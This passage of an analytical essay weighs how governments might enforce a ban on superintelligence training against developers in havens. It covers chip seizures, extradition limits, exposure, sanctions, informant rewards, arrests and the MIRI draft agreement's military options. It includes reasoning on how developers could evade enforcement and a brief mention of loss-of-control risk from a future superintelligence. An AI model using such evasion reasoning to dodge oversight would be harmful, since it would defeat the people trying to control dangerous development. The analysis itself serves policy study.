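The assumed utilisation may be too low. Epoch AI separately estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train. On 100,000 H100s that would take about 102 days, which implies utilisation of about 56 percent. Losing a fifth of the chips would then add only 26 days.

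Newer models have probably used more computation than Grok 4, but developers rarely publish the figures. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. A run five times larger than Grok 4's would need 500,000 of the same chips to finish in 165 days. The largest known data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Losing a fifth of the run's chips, now 100,000, would still add 41 days.

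A loss also matters less the later it comes. If a run would take *D* days, and the developer loses a share *f* of the chips when a fraction *r* of the work remains, the delay is

*D* × *r* × *f* ÷ (1 − *f*).

| Share of chips lost | Before the run | Halfway through | With a tenth of the work left | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 days | 9 days | 2 days | None |
| 20% | 41 days | 21 days | 4 days | None |
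| 50% | 165 days | 83 days | 17 days | None |

These delays are upper estimates, because they assume that the developer has no other chips. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and that other labs show a similar pattern. Such a developer could move chips from experiments to the run and lose almost no time on the model, although its later research would suffer. Epoch also thinks that engineers can add newly bought chips in the middle of a run.

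Very long delays may make a developer start its training run again. Epoch calculates that runs longer than about 8.6 months are usually not worthwhile, because better chips and methods appear in the meantime. In the example, the developer would have to lose about 37 percent of its chips at the start for the run to take that long.

Cutting off repairs would work slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of the chips fail each year and the developer cannot replace any of them. A 165-day training run would take only about four days longer. After three years, 27 percent of the chips would be gone, but better training methods could make up for the loss. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year.

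Delay also helps less against AI than against ransomware. The seizures of attack-for-hire sites delayed criminals by about six weeks at most, but they spared some people an attack in that time. A training run that starts with a fifth fewer chips produces the same model six weeks later. That delay helps only if the developer gives up or somebody uses the time, for example to negotiate or to stop more chips from arriving.

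After the run, police face a different problem, because the developer can copy the weights to disks in several places. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Many of these models have public weights, and the MIRI draft lets people keep using them but limits how much further anyone can train them.

Taking chips from a developer that has finished its model would still limit how widely it could deploy the model. OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between research and running its products, according to Epoch, so serving many customers takes a lot of chips. But a government that wants the model for a few hundred analysts or hackers needs far fewer.

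### Finding a crime that other countries recognise

The dual criminality rule would block most extradition requests, because training a model is a crime almost nowhere. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for bans on superintelligence, sees growing political momentum for them. His *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* reports that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence on 8 September 2026, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a similar bill in the United States. Neither bill would create an offence unless it passed, and bans in Britain and America would not make training a crime in a third country where police hoped to arrest a suspect changing planes.

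Prosecutors would also have to explain why their courts have power over a foreigner who trains AI in his own country. Ransomware harms people in the country that brings the charges, but a training run may harm nobody there while it is under way. Governments claim power over some foreign acts that threaten their security, such as forging their currency. They could argue that a dangerous training run is the same kind of threat, but other countries would have to agree. Interpol might also refuse to circulate a red notice for someone working on a state programme, because its rules ban political and military cases.

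The MIRI draft agreement would require each member to ban dangerous training and research in its own territory and punish its own researchers who broke the ban. But its articles on research, informants and enforcement contain no extradition clause and no duty to charge people in countries that have not joined. A footnote suggests that members might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity, which could give more courts a reason to hear a case.

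The legal limit also affects how easily police could find an offender. The draft would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, one five-hundredth of the computation behind Grok 4. A developer with 1,000 chips could reach that in about 33 days at the speed assumed above. The run would cost around $1.6 million, based on the roughly $2 per chip-hour implied by Epoch's Grok 4 figures, and a successful ransomware leader could afford that. Scher and colleagues think it would be easy to find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably fairly easy to find ones with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000. Under a strict limit, some offenders could therefore hide and move much as ransomware groups do. Under a looser limit, there would be only a few offenders, with enormous data centres that police could find but not enter.

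Without a shared ban, prosecutors would have to rely on ordinary crimes such as fraud or smuggling, as they have with chips. Such charges can also fall on legitimate scientists. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that came to include cases against academics accused of hiding ties to China. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021.

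Mistakes like these would harm AI enforcement, because governments would want researchers in a haven to talk to them, or to leave and work elsewhere, and researchers who expected to be treated as spies would have good reason not to do either. Most of the people on a training project would be doing work that was legal and respected until the ban. A fair law would apply only to runs that began after it took effect, and would distinguish the managers who ordered a banned run from an engineer who maintained the cooling system.

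### How the tools compare

The grades in the table are inferences about a large project, with at least tens of thousands of chips.

| Tool | Weak state that sells protection | State that tolerates a private developer | Major power that sponsors the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown | Good for rented chips and foreign accounts | Good only for what the developer keeps abroad | Slight |
| Exposure | Good, if it alarms suppliers and embarrasses officials | Moderate | Very slight |
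| Indictments and sanctions | Good | Moderate, mainly through suppliers and staff | Slight |
| Rewards | Good | Moderate | Poor without a safe way out |
| Arrests abroad | Good, because many staff would be foreigners | Moderate until the state restricts travel | Poor, with a high risk of retaliation |

### Takedowns

Takedowns would work best against a developer who rents chips in another country. If that country had banned the training run, its police could enter the data centre, stop the run and seize the partly trained weights. Even the largest developers commonly rely on other companies' data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch. A ransomware group can replace a lost server within hours, but a developer who lost 100,000 rented chips would struggle to find as many free elsewhere.

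However, developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model because chips fail during long runs. If the developer had been sending those copies home, the seizure would make it lose only the work done since the last copy and the time needed to find more chips. A few successful takedowns might also persuade other developers to move their computing home, out of reach, as some attack-for-hire sites seem to have learned to avoid American domain registrars.

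Police could instead secretly enter the developer's network, as the FBI did with Hive, and learn how large the training run was and when it would end. That would help other governments decide how urgently to act. The FBI also used its access to quietly give Hive's victims decryption keys, but a training run would have no victims to help this way. The haven's government might also treat the intrusion as an attack by another state.

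Seizing money would help little against a government-sponsored project, because the government can pay suppliers and staff at home. A private developer that has foreign investors or sells its model abroad has more to lose, but police would need to seize the money before the developer had paid for the chips.

### Exposure

Exposure hurt LockBit because its business depended on trust between people who did not know each other's names. A legal company in a haven employs people under contract and pays them through a bank, so its staff have no reason to doubt who their employer is.

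Many AI researchers also publish under their own names, because a paper on a successful model helps their careers. Police could therefore do them little harm by identifying them. In a country that regards the model as a national achievement, a foreign accusation might even improve their standing.

Exposure could do more against secret projects and the companies around them. A chipmaker, bank or university may stop dealing with a buyer once officials show that it is a front for a banned project. A government that tolerates the project may also find it harder to deny knowing about a data centre once satellite photographs of it are published. Proof that the developer lied about safety tests or misused customers' data could drive away foreign customers, much as evidence that LockBit broke its promises discouraged victims from paying. A project that serves only its own government would have no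 foreign customers to lose.

### Indictments, sanctions and researchers' careers

Charges and sanctions would probably affect suppliers more than researchers. A foreign chip distributor has property and staff that other countries can reach, and it may refuse a sanctioned customer even if the legal risk is small. Such refusals could make a project slower and more expensive before it began. Once the chips had arrived, sanctions would have much less effect.

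How much they would hurt researchers depends on how many want to live or work abroad. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Johnston and Zegart, 2025), a study from the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, traces the careers of 211 of the 223 people named as authors on the Chinese developer's first five papers. It relies on OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications.

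Johnston and Zegart found that 98 percent of the authors had been affiliated with a Chinese institution at some point. Only 24 percent had ties to the United States, and 63 percent of those had spent just one year there. More than half had trained entirely in China. Indictments that closed off American jobs would therefore have taken little from most of them.

A Hoover Institution (2026) update by the same two researchers covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 whose affiliations are known, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. Thirteen had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them returned to China.

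The most important researchers have stronger foreign ties. Of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers, only ten had purely Chinese careers, so up to 21 had studied or worked elsewhere. The 80 authors with any American affiliation are also the most cited group. Charges might therefore harm senior staff more than the average employee, although those who returned to China from America had already chosen to leave.

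These figures cover one company and count institutions. The catalogue does not record authors' plans, or whether they have children at foreign universities, own property abroad or travel to conferences. An author's name on a paper is also weak evidence of how much the project depended on that person. The study is better evidence that a major power can staff a project at home than that the staff would ignore foreign charges.

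Public charges could strengthen a project by making its staff afraid to leave. A researcher with doubts about his work might consider a job in Singapore or Canada, but if he were indicted, he would risk arrest there. Prosecutors could reduce this effect by charging only the people who directed the project and by publicly promising not to charge staff who left before a certain date.

### Rewards

A tip about a training project could be useful even if police never arrested anyone. Satellite images and power consumption can reveal a large data centre, but they are poor evidence of what its chips are doing. An engineer could say whether the chips were training a banned model, how much training remained and which front companies had bought the chips. He might also have a motive that ransomware affiliates lack. Scher and colleagues suggest that people working on a secret project may fear what it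 could produce.

Informing would also cost him more. The earlier calculation for a ransomware insider in Russia needs larger numbers here, because a leading researcher may earn a great deal and a government may treat informing as treason. Suppose he would lose $1 million in income, would value the harm of being caught at $20 million and has a 5 percent chance of being caught. His expected cost is

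$1 million + 0.05 × $20 million = $2 million.

A $10 million reward would tempt him only if he thought he had at least a 20 percent chance of receiving it. If a foreign government first moved him out and found him a comparable job, cutting his risk to 1 percent, his expected cost would fall to $200,000 and a 2 percent chance would be enough. Without that help, the reward would have to be $100 million to tempt him at a 2 percent chance. These figures are invented, but for well-paid people under close watch, a safe exit is probably worth more than a larger reward.

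The MIRI draft relies more on protecting informants than on paying them. Member countries would offer informants and their families asylum or similar protection, travel documents and safe transit. The wording covers anyone who reports, in good faith, activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction, so a researcher in a non-member country would apparently qualify. Scher and colleagues also considered paying informants, but warned that governments might see this as paying citizens to betray their own countries.

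The draft's commentary cites two American precedents for asylum. A 1949 law allowed up to 100 defectors and their immediate families to settle in the United States each year, and a 1992 law provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states with expertise in weapons or other advanced technology. These schemes depended on scientists being able to leave, which travel restrictions like China's could prevent.

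### Arrests abroad

A large team makes it more likely that police will catch somebody. Suppose a project has 150 key people, and each makes one trip a year with the 5 percent risk of arrest used earlier for a travelling hacker. If the risks are independent, the chance that police arrest at least one of them in a year is

1 − 0.95¹⁵⁰ ≈ 99.95 percent.

On average they would arrest between seven and eight people, or 5 percent of the team. But the others would probably stop travelling after the first arrest, so the project would lose fewer people than this. The computers would keep running, and a major developer usually has more than one engineer who can restart a failed run.

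Arresting a key member of the team at the right time could do more damage. A small team in a weak state might have only two or three people able to repair a failed training run, and many such people would probably be foreigners who flew in and out. Their home countries might also be willing to prosecute them. An arrest before the run began would be most useful, because the suspect could tell investigators who had supplied the chips.

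Arresting a researcher from a major power could easily do more harm than good. The arresting country would risk reprisals like those Canada suffered after arresting Meng Wanzhou. The researcher's government would probably value him more than a basketball player, so a swap might send him home before any trial.

### Steps beyond policing

Scher and colleagues designed the MIRI draft for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They treat developers outside the coalition as a central problem. They estimate that an American pause alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without worldwide enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

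The draft would put pressure on non-members mainly by restricting their supplies. Members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the equipment to make them, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips. Broken AI chips would count as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction, and salvaging parts from them would require permission. Non-members could still rent chips in member countries under supervision, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this too. The restrictions would also give countries a reason to join, since members could own and make chips under monitoring.

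The draft also aims to find work for experts who lose their jobs to the ban. Its commentary cites the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, as a model. This could work in a weak haven that depended on hired foreigners, but a state sponsor would more likely pay its researchers whatever was needed to keep them.

If a developer went ahead anyway, members could first respond with the trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and appeal to the UN Security Council listed in Article XII. They could then take "Protective Actions", which include hacking the project to sabotage it, seizing its chips and destroying hardware by military force. In an emergency they could skip the earlier steps. Any action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the acting state would have to announce its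 targets and the conditions for stopping. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the coalition's Executive Council would review the action afterwards.

Force could destroy data centres that police cannot reach. Epoch estimates that a very large data centre takes about two years to build, so destroying one would delay the next model far longer than intercepting a fifth of its chips. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents Stuxnet, a computer program that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They acknowledge that these precedents show such measures are feasible but do not guarantee that they will work.

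An important weakness in the legal argument is that Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Training a model is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense, and lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike before an attack begins. Members could agree to accept the draft's broader reading, but a non-member whose data centre they bombed would not have agreed to it.

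The draft also assumes that the two countries best able to protect a large project would be enforcing the ban. At first the Executive Council would consist only of the United States and China, and it could order a surprise inspection only by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own facilities. Article XII would still let a member act alone on credible evidence, but if one of those two had a secret project, acting against it would mean one nuclear power attacking another.

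Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. The wider argument for one also has a gap. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book on which the MIRI draft builds. It finds the claim that superintelligence would be catastrophic much better supported than the claims that a treaty is the best response and that governments must adopt it now. A government could accept the danger and still prefer a narrower agreement that did not commit it to military action.

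No agreement could reliably recover a model that its developer had already copied. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes that governments publicly agree in advance that the punishment for breaking an AI agreement will outweigh the advantage gained. Manheim thinks this would strengthen other agreements without new machinery, and would also show any future superintelligence how to remedy the breach that created it. The effect on a superintelligence is speculative, since nobody knows whether such a system would care about the agreement. Strengthening other agreements depends on governments being able to carry out the threat, and a haven that expected the finished model to make it much stronger might doubt that they could. It would also have a reason to finish quickly.
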